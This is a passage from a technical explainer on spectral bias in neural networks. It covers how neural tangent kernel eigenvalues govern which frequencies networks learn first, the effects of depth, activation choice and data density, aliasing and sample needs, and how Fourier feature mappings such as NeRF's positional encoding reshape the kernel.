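| Two layers, no biases (even k) | 2.15 | 2.74 |
| Two layers, with biases | 1.94 | 2.87 |
| Five hidden layers | 1.94 | – |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2.11 | 3.13 |

The bias-free networks made no significant progress on odd frequencies from 3 upwards. With cross-entropy loss, which the theory doesn't cover, the ten-layer network gave a power of 2.34 on the circle. The measurements agree well with the theory, especially given that the deep networks were only 256 neurons wide. But Basri and colleagues scaled each theoretical curve to fit the measurements, so the results test how training time grows with frequency, not how long training takes. Each run used a single wave, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks learn the waves in a mixed target independently.

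### Higher dimensions

When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. Each harmonic has a degree k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and harmonics of higher degree vary faster. By the Funk–Hecke theorem, the spherical harmonics are eigenfunctions of every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. All harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue.

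Bietti and Mairal proved that for their bias-free network, with inputs uniform on the unit sphere in p dimensions, the non-zero eigenvalues fall as k^(−p) when the frequency k is large. The circle is the case p = 2. In ten dimensions, doubling a high frequency makes learning about a thousand times slower. Training only the last layer makes the eigenvalues fall faster, as k^(−p−2).

This power law describes frequencies much higher than the dimension, which are rarely relevant when inputs have hundreds of coordinates. For such inputs, counting harmonics gives a more useful bound. The eigenvalues, each counted once per harmonic, add up to κ(0), which is 2 in this example. The circle has only two waves for each frequency, but the sphere in ten dimensions has 54 harmonics of degree 2 and 660 of degree 4. The degree-4 harmonics all share one eigenvalue, so it can be at most 2/660, or about 0.003,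 compared with 0.017 on the circle.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* gives a lower bound of order d^(1−k) on the eigenvalues for even k, on a sphere in d + 1 dimensions with d much larger than k. The bound therefore falls by a factor of about d with each additional degree. It also seems too high by a factor of about d, because it gives the degree-1 eigenvalue a constant size, but there are d + 1 harmonics of degree 1 and their eigenvalues must add up to no more than κ(0). Correcting this would not change how fast the bound falls with degree.

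In a test on the sphere in ten dimensions, a network with 4,096 hidden neurons and 1,000 examples learned components of degrees 1, 2 and 4 in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. But MNIST images have 784 dimensions, and the sphere in 784 dimensions has 307,719 harmonics of degree 2, about five times the number of training images. There are therefore too few images to determine even the degree-2 part of a general function on the sphere.

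### Depth and convolution

Adding layers changes the size of the eigenvalues but not the power law. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that for fully connected ReLU networks with biases, the eigenvalues on the sphere in p dimensions fall no faster than k^(−p) at any depth. With two layers they fall at exactly this rate. Numerical calculations suggest the same for deeper networks, and Dandi and Jacot report that Bietti and Bach later proved it. The Laplace kernel's eigenvalues also fall at this rate. That kernel decays exponentially with the distance between inputs and has a similar kink at zero distance.

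In the calculations of *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, deeper networks learned low frequencies faster than shallow ones, although learning times grew at the same rate for large k. Deep networks also seem able to learn odd frequencies without bias terms. A second hidden layer applies ReLU to a mixture of one-cycle waves and even-frequency waves, and products of the two have odd frequencies.

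*On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) again finds that the eigenvalues follow power laws, this time for convolutional ReLU networks. The eigenfunctions are products of spherical harmonics, one for each pixel's channels. The proof assumes that each pixel's channel values are normalised and uniformly distributed, which isn't true of real images.

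### Smooth activations

If the activation function is smooth, its kernel has no kink to stop the repeated integration by parts, and the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* describes the decay as exponential for activations such as tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In its experiments on reconstructing smooth functions from physics, ReLU gave less smooth results.

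The Gaussian kernel shows how large the difference can be. On the unit circle it equals exp(cos φ − 1), which we double so that it equals 2 at φ = 0, as the ReLU kernel does. Its eigenvalue at k = 2 is then 0.10, slightly below the ReLU kernel's 0.158. At k = 8 its eigenvalue is about 0.00000007, and cutting the error to 1% would take about 60 million time units, compared with 1,350 for the ReLU kernel.

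The frequency at which the fast decay begins depends on the initial weights. A tanh neuron with large weights is almost a step function, and the two differ noticeably only at very high frequencies. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a suitably initialised network with S-shaped activations had no spectral bias.

The power law reported in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026) doesn't contradict the exponential law, because it reflects the ends of the interval used in the measurement and doesn't give the decay rate of the eigenvalues. Duraisamy computed the NTK of a four-layer tanh network at 256 points between 0 and 1, and measured how strongly it responds to sine waves of different frequencies k. The response fell as k^(−2.01), and Duraisamy takes this to be the theoretical rate for smooth activations. But sine waves are not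 the eigenfunctions on an interval, because the two ends don't join up as they do on a circle. Even the kernel x·x', which is smooth and has only one non-zero eigenvalue, gives a response that falls exactly as k^(−2) in this measurement.

A k² law may still be a useful guide to training on an interval. When Duraisamy trained the network on four sine waves of equal amplitude, the wave with 15 cycles took 158 times as many iterations as the wave with one cycle. The law predicts 225 times as many.

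### Unevenly spread data

Real data are rarely uniform. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* works out what happens on a circle divided into regions, each with its own constant density p of training inputs. For a two-layer ReLU network that trains its hidden layer and biases, the eigenfunctions satisfy

f″ = −p f/(πλ).

In a region of constant density p, the solution is a wave whose frequency ω satisfies λ = p/(πω²). Each eigenfunction has a single eigenvalue across the whole circle, so it must oscillate faster where the data are denser. In a region with four times the density of another, the wave has twice the frequency. The eigenfunctions computed for this network and for one of depth 10 matched the formula closely.

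A network therefore learns a given frequency more slowly where examples are sparse. The same paper proves that learning a wave of frequency k over the whole circle takes time at most of order k²/p*, where p* is the lowest density of examples. Experiments on higher-dimensional spheres suggest the same dependence on density, with a higher power of k.

Unevenly spaced training points complicate early stopping. In one example, the target was the sum of a slow wave and a fast one, and half of the circle had many more training points than the other half. The network took 40 epochs to fit the slow wave in the sparse half, and by then it had fit most of the fast wave in the dense half. If the fast wave were noise, no stopping time would work well for the whole circle.

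The theory for more general distributions is less explicit. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias remains when the data are non-uniform, using a quadrature rule, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum over the available points. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* tested three uneven distributions on a sphere, including one with three quarters of the examples in one half of the sphere and another with three overlapping clusters. Spherical harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions in these cases, but the network still learned the lower degrees relatively faster.

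### Principal modes of the dataset

If the data help determine the eigenfunctions, frequency may not be the most general way to describe the bias. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, argue that networks are biased towards the dataset's principal modes, the patterns across examples that account for most of the variation in the inputs. On their account, a preference for low frequencies is a special case.

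The argument applies to networks that are infinitely wide and then made infinitely deep, with smooth activations such as tanh or sine. The initial weights must have a critical variance, at which deep layers still preserve the differences between inputs. In this limit, the NTK becomes proportional to the similarity between the last layer's responses to two inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the cosine similarity of the inputs themselves, so the kernel's eigenvectors are close to the dataset's principal modes. On the unit circle, cosine similarity is cos φ, which contains only frequency 1.

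A different representation of the same inputs can change the order. Combette and colleagues replace a one-dimensional coordinate with many sine waves, whose frequencies come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue at frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/(2σ²)) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/(2σ²)).

If μ is zero, low frequencies have the largest eigenvalues, as usual. But with μ = 10 and σ = 2, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 130,000 times that of the constant function, so the network would learn the frequency-10 part of its targets long before their average.

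The claim is broader than the proof, which doesn't cover ReLU and relies on a kernel that is nearly linear in the inputs. A linear model, with kernel x·x', is biased towards principal modes in the same way. The numerical evidence also comes from kernels before training. In sine networks 128 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, with orthogonally initialized weights, the eigenvectors of the NTK and the similarity matrix agreed almost perfectly. The predicted order of learning follows only if the kernel stays fixed during training.

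## Slow to learn is not the same as impossible to represent

The claim that neural networks struggle with high frequencies can mean four different things:

- No setting of the weights produces the function.
- Suitable weights exist, but gradient descent takes a long time to reach them.
- The network fits the function at the training points but predicts badly between them.
- The network produces the function, but small changes to the weights destroy it.

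The kernel theory describes how fast a network trains and what it predicts between the training points. It does not cover whether weights that can represent the target function exist, or how precise those weights must be.

Strictly, a function is hard to represent if any network that produces it to a given accuracy must have very many neurons or very large weights. A function is slow to learn if it takes many training steps, and undetermined if other functions fit the training points equally well. NTK eigenvalues can show that a function is slow to learn or undetermined, but generally not that it is hard to represent. An exception is the bias-free network on the circle, which can't represent the odd frequencies with zero eigenvalues because they are missing from every neuron.

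### How many neurons a wave needs

With one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU neuron adds one kink to the network's output. A sawtooth that rises and falls k times has 2k straight pieces and 2k − 1 kinks, so it needs at least 2k − 1 neurons. The number of neurons needed grows in proportion to the frequency. Fifty teeth need 99 neurons, and the network that Rahaman and colleagues trained on waves of up to 50 cycles had far more than that, so expressive power was not the obstacle.

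Depth makes sawtooths much cheaper. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, starts from a "mirror map" made of three ReLU neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, which makes one tooth. If this output goes into a second copy of the map, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1 while x covers the first half of the interval, and so produces a complete tooth. Over the second half, it receives the same values in reverse and produces another. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth, so ten copies make 512 teeth with 30 neurons, whereas a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023.

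The general argument rests on counting linear pieces. The sum of two piecewise-linear functions has at most as many pieces as the two have together, but feeding one into the other can multiply the number of pieces. A ReLU network with l layers of m neurons therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces. Telgarsky applies this bound to evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. With 2^23 points, about 8.4 million, any network with two layers of 512 neurons gets at least a sixth of them wrong, while one with 46 layers of two neurons can get them all right. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) extends the theorem to a much wider class of activation functions, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, restates this later version.

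The deep sawtooth needs few neurons, but its weights of 2 and −4 steepen the function at every stage, so after ten copies its slope is 1,024. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) prevent this compounding by capping the total size of the weights into each hidden neuron, and they measure complexity by the total size of the output weights. With one hidden layer and input weights of at most 1, the 512-tooth sawtooth needs output weights totalling about 2.1 million, since each of its 1,023 kinks changes the slope by 2,048. They prove that for ReLU networks with one input, extra layers can reduce this total only by a constant factor, no matter how many are added. Whether a fast sawtooth is hard for a deep network to represent, in the strict sense, therefore depends on whether one measures the number of neurons or the size of the weights.

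### Why such functions are fragile

The deep sawtooth also needs precise weights. Suppose the first copy of the mirror map peaks at 0.9 instead of 1, and the other copies are perfect. At x = 1/2, every later copy should output 0, but the second outputs 0.2, the third 0.4 and the fourth 0.8, because each copy doubles the error it receives.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared. But *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of pieces. Settings that produce many pieces therefore fill a region of non-zero volume, though that region may be tiny.

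Typical networks have far fewer linear pieces than the exponential limit. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the number of neurons. In networks trained on MNIST, the number fell early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of the number of neurons throughout. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found that virtually all ReLU networks with random weights compute low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, however, deeper networks and larger weights gave much more complex functions.

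These results show that high-frequency functions are rare among ReLU networks with random weights, which agrees with the weight-perturbation test by Rahaman and colleagues. The results don't rule out learning such functions through training. Gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random, and Teney and colleagues note that it can still find the precise weights that complex functions need.

### What the training points leave open

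Even a network trained until it fits every example may get a high-frequency function wrong, because the examples may not determine it. If the training inputs are 20 evenly spaced points around a circle, cos 16φ advances by 16/20 of a cycle from one point to the next. Going back by 4/20 leads to the same place in the cycle, so cos 16φ equals cos 4φ at all 20 points. In general, n evenly spaced points cannot identify a frequency above n/2, because some slower wave always fits them equally well. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) uses the term "exact aliases" for functions that agree at every sampled point.

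The kernel decides between aliases. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) gives a formula for how regression with Fourier features divides a wave's amplitude among them. In kernel terms, each alias gets a share proportional to its eigenvalue. For the bias-free ReLU network from the previous section, training to convergence on cos 16φ at these 20 points gives about

0.90 cos 4φ + 0.04 cos 16φ,

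plus small amounts of faster waves. If the true function is cos 4φ, this is a good prediction. If it is cos 16φ, the squared error is about 1.7 times what the network would get by predicting zero everywhere. Further training can't help, as the training error is already zero. The experiment by Rahaman and colleagues was well inside the limit, so the slow learning they saw was not a sampling problem.

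Randomly placed points have no such sharp cutoff. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived an approximate formula for the average test error of kernel regression. If the fit passes through all n training points, their result amounts to giving each eigenfunction a score between 0 and 1,

s_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

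where κ is the threshold at which all the scores add up to n. Eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far above κ score nearly 1, and those far below it score nearly 0. The share of squared test error left for component i is

(1 − s_i)² / (1 − Σ s_j²/n).

More samples lower κ, so the fit picks up eigenfunctions in order of eigenvalue. For the bias-free ReLU kernel on the circle, the formula gives:

| Frequency | Error left, 20 points | 80 points | 320 points |
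|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 23% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 16 | 100% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 32 | 180% | 18% | 0.1% |

The fit is perfect at the training points in every case. Values above 100% arise because, as in the example with cos 16φ, the fit turns a fast wave into slower waves that aren't in the target.

The eigenfunctions that need less training thus also need fewer samples, but more training can't make up for a lack of samples. Learning frequency 32 on the circle takes about 17 times as much training as learning frequency 8, but only about four times as many samples.

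In high dimensions, the number of examples needed grows much faster with frequency. All spherical harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue, so the kernel can't learn some of them much earlier than others. Bordelon and colleagues found that the error for a degree starts to fall when the number of examples is close to the number of harmonics of that degree. In 30 dimensions, there are 464 harmonics of degree 2 and 40,455 of degree 4.

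The tests of the theory covered real networks as well as kernels. A two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 neurons and 30-dimensional inputs matched the predicted curves for targets of a single degree. A four-layer network with 500 neurons per layer also matched them. It began to learn degree-2 targets only with more than 200 examples and made no progress on degree 4 in the range tested. The total error on a set of 8,000 MNIST images also matched the prediction.

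The MNIST prediction required the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix for those images. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by approximating the eigenfunctions with Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to normally distributed data, along the directions in which the images vary. Each eigenvalue is a constant set by the polynomial's degree, multiplied by the variance along each direction once for every power of that direction in the polynomial. A quadratic function of a high-variance direction can therefore be learned before a linear function of a low-variance one.

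The proof of the approximation covers only Gaussian data in two limiting cases, but the approximation also predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. On CIFAR-5m, networks whose internal features changed during training also learned the polynomials in the predicted order, which suggests that the order can hold outside the fixed-kernel regime.

### When the bias helps

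A preference for slow variation is useful when nearby inputs usually have the same answer. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by learning an activation function for each dataset, chosen to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, the learned functions performed only slightly better than ReLU, and those that started as ReLU ended up close to the widely used GELU.

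On the same images, learned activations gave clear gains when the network instead had to output the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit. The trained networks' outputs also varied more rapidly between examples. A 4 and a 9 can look alike, but their outputs must differ by 5. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. So the usefulness of spectral bias depends on the target as well as the inputs.

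Spectral bias appears to improve image reconstruction. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a formula for a convolutional network's output that leaves out spectral bias. Averaging the formula over small random changes to the input, which damps high frequencies, improved its reconstructions by about 1 dB, reducing squared error by roughly a fifth, and brought them 1 to 3 dB closer to the output of real networks. The evidence is indirect because the averaging only imitates spectral bias.

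Noisy labels are the classic argument for the bias, but the evidence from them is more mixed. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which accuracy on the mislabelled training images first fell and later rose to 100%. The networks learned the shared pattern before they memorised the wrong labels, so stopping training between those two stages could help.

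In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 pictures of each, plus 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Shallow networks and models with fixed features got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks hardly got worse, and their best test results came after they had fitted every random label.

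They also showed that a fixed kernel can behave this way. In high dimensions, the kernels they study split into a part that learns a linear rule and a part that affects predictions almost only at the training points. If the second part is strong enough, the model can fit a random label without disturbing its predictions elsewhere. For one kernel, stopping early helped only when more than 26% of the labels were random, and then by a few tenths of a percentage point. So early stopping may not be worthwhile even when a model learns the signal before the noise.

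### When the bias hurts

The bias does the most damage when fine detail matters out of proportion to its share of the error. In Duraisamy's test with four sine waves of equal amplitude, the 15-cycle wave is learned slowly, and a network that has learned only the other three is missing a quarter of the target's variance. But differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so the same network is missing 79% of the squared slope. Duraisamy emphasizes this because fluxes, stresses and energy dissipation depend on derivatives. A physical simulation can have a small average error and still get these quantities wrong.

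Spectral bias doesn't affect every physical problem. Solving Poisson's equation divides the input's component at each frequency k by k², so the solution contains little high-frequency detail for a network to miss. Turbulence is much harder because the flow keeps regenerating fine structure. If the largest and smallest scales differ by a factor of 10,000 and training time grows as k², the smallest scales take 100 million times as long to learn as the largest.

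Networks that reproduce a single image from pixel coordinates have a similar problem. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) shows that standard activations blur the image, and that the errors are larger in its gradients, which capture the edges. Getting a network to fit high frequencies doesn't always solve this, because noise has high frequencies too. In *Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias for Self-Supervised Image Denoising*, Zhang and Li (2025) found that networks trained to remove noise by predicting one noisy copy of an image from another lost fine structure, and also learned the noise as they fitted higher frequencies. Zhang and Li had to add a separate step to distinguish detail from noise, because the two can't be told apart by frequency alone.

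## How Fourier features change the kernel

An ordinary ReLU network that learns an image from pixel coordinates blurs it, because its kernel has very small eigenvalues at high frequencies. The most common remedy changes only the input, replacing the raw coordinates with Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the coordinates at several frequencies.

### The encoding in NeRF

This remedy became well known through NeRF, a method for generating new views of a scene from photographs. A network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. Adding up these colours along a camera ray, weighted by density, gives the colour of one pixel. *NeRF* (2020) reports that raw coordinates gave oversmoothed renderings, and connects this with the findings of Rahaman and colleagues. The solution was to replace each coordinate p, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with

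(sin πp, cos πp, sin 2πp, cos 2πp, …, sin 2^(L−1)πp, cos 2^(L−1)πp).

For positions, L = 10, so each coordinate becomes 20 numbers and the fastest wave completes 512 cycles across the scene. For viewing directions, L = 4.

On eight synthetic scenes, the encoding raised the quality of unseen views from 28.77 to 31.01 decibels (dB). A 10 dB increase means a tenfold smaller squared error, so this gain cut the squared error by about 40%. Using five position frequencies instead of ten gave 30.59 dB, and using 15 gave 30.81 dB. The paper suggests that extra frequencies stop helping once they exceed the highest frequency in the photographs, but it does not explain why the encoding works or how to choose the frequencies.

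Transformers use similar sines and cosines, but *NeRF* points out that the purpose is different. A transformer needs them because the rest of its architecture carries no information about token order.

### Deriving the composed kernel

The theory came a few months later from Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*. Several of them had also worked on NeRF. They consider a general mapping

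γ(v) = [a_1 cos 2πb_1·v, a_1 sin 2πb_1·v, …, a_m cos 2πb_m·v, a_m sin 2πb_m·v],

where v is the coordinate, the b_j are the frequencies and the a_j are their amplitudes. If v has several coordinates, each b_j is a vector that gives the wave's direction as well as its frequency.

Because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the inner product of two mapped points is

γ(v)·γ(v') = Σ a_j² cos(2πb_j·Δ), with Δ = v − v'.

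The sum depends on the original coordinates only through their difference, Δ. When Δ = 0, the sum is Σ a_j², so all mapped points lie on the same sphere centered at the origin. On this sphere, the infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the inner product of its inputs. The NTK of the Fourier mapping and network together, called the composed kernel, therefore depends only on Δ.

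When the points are evenly spaced and the frequencies are whole numbers, the eigenvalues are the kernel's Fourier coefficients, as on the circle. The discrete Fourier transform of a single row of the Gram matrix gives all of them. Repeating the calculation with different a_j and b_j shows how fast an infinitely wide network would learn each frequency.

Without a Fourier feature mapping, the kernel depends on where the points lie as well as how far apart they are. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped curve and on shifted copies of it. With raw coordinates, the network fit the curve well when it was centred at zero but less well when it was centred elsewhere. Wrapping the coordinate once around a circle, the mapping with a single frequency of 1, made the fit equally good wherever the curve was centred.

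### Moving the eigenvalues on the circle

A higher mapping frequency can make a high-frequency target much faster to learn. When the inputs to a bias-free ReLU network wrap once around the circle, a target with 32 cycles has an eigenvalue of only 0.0002. If v, which runs from 0 to 1, is instead mapped to [cos 2π16v, sin 2π16v], the input goes around the circle 16 times, so the same target has only two cycles per turn. Its eigenvalue rises to 0.158, and the time needed to cut its error to 1% falls from about 23,000 units to 29, a speedup of about 790 times.

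However, the mapped input repeats every sixteenth of the range, so the network's output does too. Frequencies that are not multiples of 16 therefore have eigenvalue zero, and the network cannot represent them with any weights.

Using frequencies 1 and 16 together, with a_j² = 1/2 for each, removes the repetition. To see which frequencies the network can then learn, write u for the inner product of the mapped points. The kernel of this network is

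κ = 1/π + u + (3/(2π))u² + (5/(24π))u⁴ + …,

where u = ½ cos 2πΔ + ½ cos 2π16Δ. The term in u gives frequencies 1 and 16. Squaring u multiplies the two cosines together, which produces waves at the difference and the sum of their frequencies, 15 and 17. The fourth power adds 13 and 19, among others. The three mappings compare as follows:

| Frequency of target | Eigenvalue, mapped at 1 | Mapped at 16 | Mapped at 1 and 16 |
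|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.0008 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.158 | 0.038 |

The eigenvalues for all the waves still add up to κ(0) = 2, so raising some lowers others. Frequency 8, halfway between the mapped frequencies, is now harder to learn than with the plain circle. Covering a range evenly takes many mapped frequencies, spaced closely enough that the waves around each one fill the gaps.

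Adding layers to the network helps fill the gaps between the mapped frequencies. Each layer applies another nonlinear function to the kernel, which creates more sums and differences of those frequencies. Tancik and colleagues computed composed kernels at several depths and found that power spread more widely around each mapped frequency in deeper networks. In their image experiments, deeper networks also needed fewer Fourier features to reach the same quality.

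In *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations*, Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021) showed that a network with a sinusoidal input mapping can produce only frequencies that are sums and differences of whole-number multiples of the mapped frequencies. If the activation is a polynomial of degree K and the network has L layers, the whole numbers in each combination add up to at most K^(L−1). The range of available frequencies can therefore grow exponentially with depth, while the number of parameters grows linearly.

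They showed the effect of the missing frequencies on a photograph. With a single mapped frequency that repeated twice across the image, the network could produce only frequencies that repeated an even number of times, and the result looked like several shifted copies of the photograph laid over one another. Halving the mapped frequency removed the copies but left the image blurred, because the network gave very little weight to the higher multiples of that frequency.

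### Too little bandwidth and too much

A network fits the training points quickly if its kernel has a large bandwidth, meaning substantial eigenvalues over a wide range of frequencies. That isn't always desirable, because the fit also gives more weight to high-frequency aliases of the target, which match it at the training points but differ between them. At 32 evenly spaced points, for example, waves with 3 and 29 cycles are aliases. If a wide kernel has equal eigenvalues for these two waves and almost zero for their other aliases, a network trained on the 3-cycle wave converges to half of that wave plus half of the 29-cycle wave. Its squared error between the points is then half that of predicting zero.

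Tancik and colleagues tested this trade-off by training a network with four layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 32 points from a random function whose amplitudes fall in proportion to 1/frequency. They then measured the test error at points in between. The mapping used every whole-number frequency from 1 to 16, with amplitudes a_j = 1/j^p. All 16 frequencies have the same amplitude when p = 0, and the higher ones shrink as p grows, until little except frequency 1 is left.

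The wider the kernel, the faster the training error fell. With narrow kernels, the high-frequency part of the error hardly fell. But the test error was lowest at p = 1, where the kernel covered the frequencies in the target and had little power beyond them. Wider kernels made the network overfit.

The fixed-kernel theory accurately predicted these effects, including the roughly exponential decay of each frequency's training error. This strongly supports the theory in a setting that suits it well, with few points, one coordinate and a wide network.

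In the same setting, Tancik and colleagues also used the theory to choose the mapping. They adjusted the amplitudes by gradient descent to minimize the predicted validation error. The resulting mappings worked as well as the best choice of p. But this method needs a sine and cosine pair for every whole-number frequency, which is impractical for images and volumes. A grid of 256 × 256 pixels needs about 33,000 pairs.

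### Sampling the frequencies

For larger problems, Tancik and colleagues drew a small number of frequencies at random. In a one-dimensional test with 1,024 training points, they drew only 16 frequencies from each of four families of distributions: Gaussian, uniform, Laplacian, and uniform on a logarithmic scale. The last is the random counterpart of NeRF's powers of two. All four gave the same performance curve when plotted against the standard deviation of the sampled frequencies, with underfitting when it was too small and overfitting when it was too large. The best sets of 16 performed as well as a full set, which is consistent with the network learning frequencies that lie between the mapped ones.

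They then compared mappings on images and several reconstruction problems. In the image tests, a network with four layers of 256 units trained on a quarter of the pixels, and they measured its error on other pixels. They chose the scale of each mapping on 16 images and tested it on 16 more. The table also includes reconstruction of brain volumes from about 13% of their MRI measurements, and a simplified version of NeRF. All values are in dB:

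| Input | Natural images | Text images | MRI | NeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 | 26.14 | 22.41 |
| One cycle per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 | 28.58 | 23.16 |
| Positional encoding | 24.95 | 27.57 | 32.23 | 25.28 |
| Gaussian random frequencies | 25.57 | 30.47 | 34.51 | 25.48 |

Gaussian features reduced the squared error by a factor of about four on natural images and 16 on images of text, compared with raw coordinates. They outperformed positional encoding by only 0.62 dB on natural images, where the standard deviation between images was about 4 dB. Having a suitable range of frequencies mattered much more than the choice between these two mappings.

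All the waves in positional encoding run along the coordinate axes, which is a clear weakness. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 64 images, each containing one wave at one of 16 angles. Positional encoding did worse when the wave ran diagonally, while Gaussian features did about equally well at every angle.

In the MRI test, the loss compares the network's output with measured Fourier coefficients instead of pixel values, so unmeasured frequencies contribute nothing to it. The network's predictions at those frequencies depend on its kernel, so the mapping acts as an assumption about the missing data as well as speeding up training.

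Tancik and colleagues let Adam train the a_j and b_j along with the network's weights, starting from three different scales, but the frequencies barely moved and performance did not improve. This is probably because waves whose frequencies differ by several cycles are almost uncorrelated over the training range, so an error at frequency 40 gives little information about which way to move a feature at frequency 20. They still had to try several scales and compare them on validation data to find a good one.

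The theory explains less about these larger experiments than about the 32-point test. Tancik and colleagues state that their approximation holds only for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data, but they trained the image networks with Adam. Those networks were also only 256 units wide. The results match the predicted effects of changing the bandwidth but don't test the predicted learning speeds.

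### Several scales at once

If the mapping determines which eigenvalues are largest, changing it could reverse the usual order of learning. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020) did this in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, using a target made of two waves of equal amplitude, one with a single cycle and one with ten. Their network had four layers of 100 tanh units, and they drew the mapped frequencies from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The network learned the slow wave first when σ was 1 and the fast wave first when σ was 10. They prefer the term "eigenvector bias" to "spectral bias" because the network first learns the patterns with the largest NTK eigenvalues.

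A calculation for a single mapped frequency b helps explain why. If the kernel is cos b(x − x') on the interval from 0 to 1, its two non-zero eigenvalues are (1 ± sin b/b)/2. For b = 1 they are 0.92 and 0.08, and the larger one belongs to a nearly constant pattern. For b = 10 they are 0.53 and 0.47, and both patterns oscillate. The calculation assumes that only the output weights are trained, so Wang and colleagues checked numerically that the leading eigenvectors of deeper networks also have higher frequencies when σ is larger.

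High-frequency features cause overfitting when the target has only low frequencies. Wang and colleagues trained the σ = 10 network on 20 points from sin πx + sin 2πx. The network fitted the points almost perfectly but oscillated rapidly between them.

They were mainly interested in physics-informed neural networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation by reducing how much their output violates it. One test was Poisson's equation with the solution sin 2πx + 0.1 sin 50πx. An ordinary network with five layers of 200 units failed to find it in ten million training steps. With one set of Fourier features, a smaller network captured the low-frequency wave when σ was 1 and the high-frequency one when σ was 50, but neither value let it capture both. Across the values of σ they tried between 1 and 50, the error ranged from 10% to more than 100%.

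They then used two sets of features, with σ = 1 and σ = 10, passed both through the same hidden layers, and combined the results in a final layer. After 40,000 steps the error was 0.14%.

Fourier features can't fix every problem with such networks. For a wave equation, Wang and colleagues used separate features for space and time, but the error stayed at about 100%. One part of the loss was falling much faster than another. Adjusting the weights of the different parts of the loss during training didn't work on its own either, but combining it with the features reduced the error to 0.1%.

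The method also requires some idea of which frequencies the solution contains. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this dependence. They start with a bank of random frequencies and copies multiplied by 2, 4, 8 and so on. The network learns how quickly the features' amplitudes should fall with frequency, and an attention mechanism uses the input to weight groups of features differently in different places. After a first round of training, they take the Fourier transform of the network's output, add its strongest frequencies to the bank and continue training. This last step can work only if the first round has picked up some trace of the frequencies the network needs.

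Feng and colleagues also show that the differential equation itself can reverse the order in which a network learns frequencies. They used different losses to train the same Fourier-feature network on the same solution of Poisson's equation, which contained cos πx, cos 6πx and cos 36πx. When trained directly on the solution's values, the network learned the two slower waves first. When trained on how far its output violated the equation, it learned the fastest wave first, and the error in the slowest stayed large throughout the 3,000 epochs shown.

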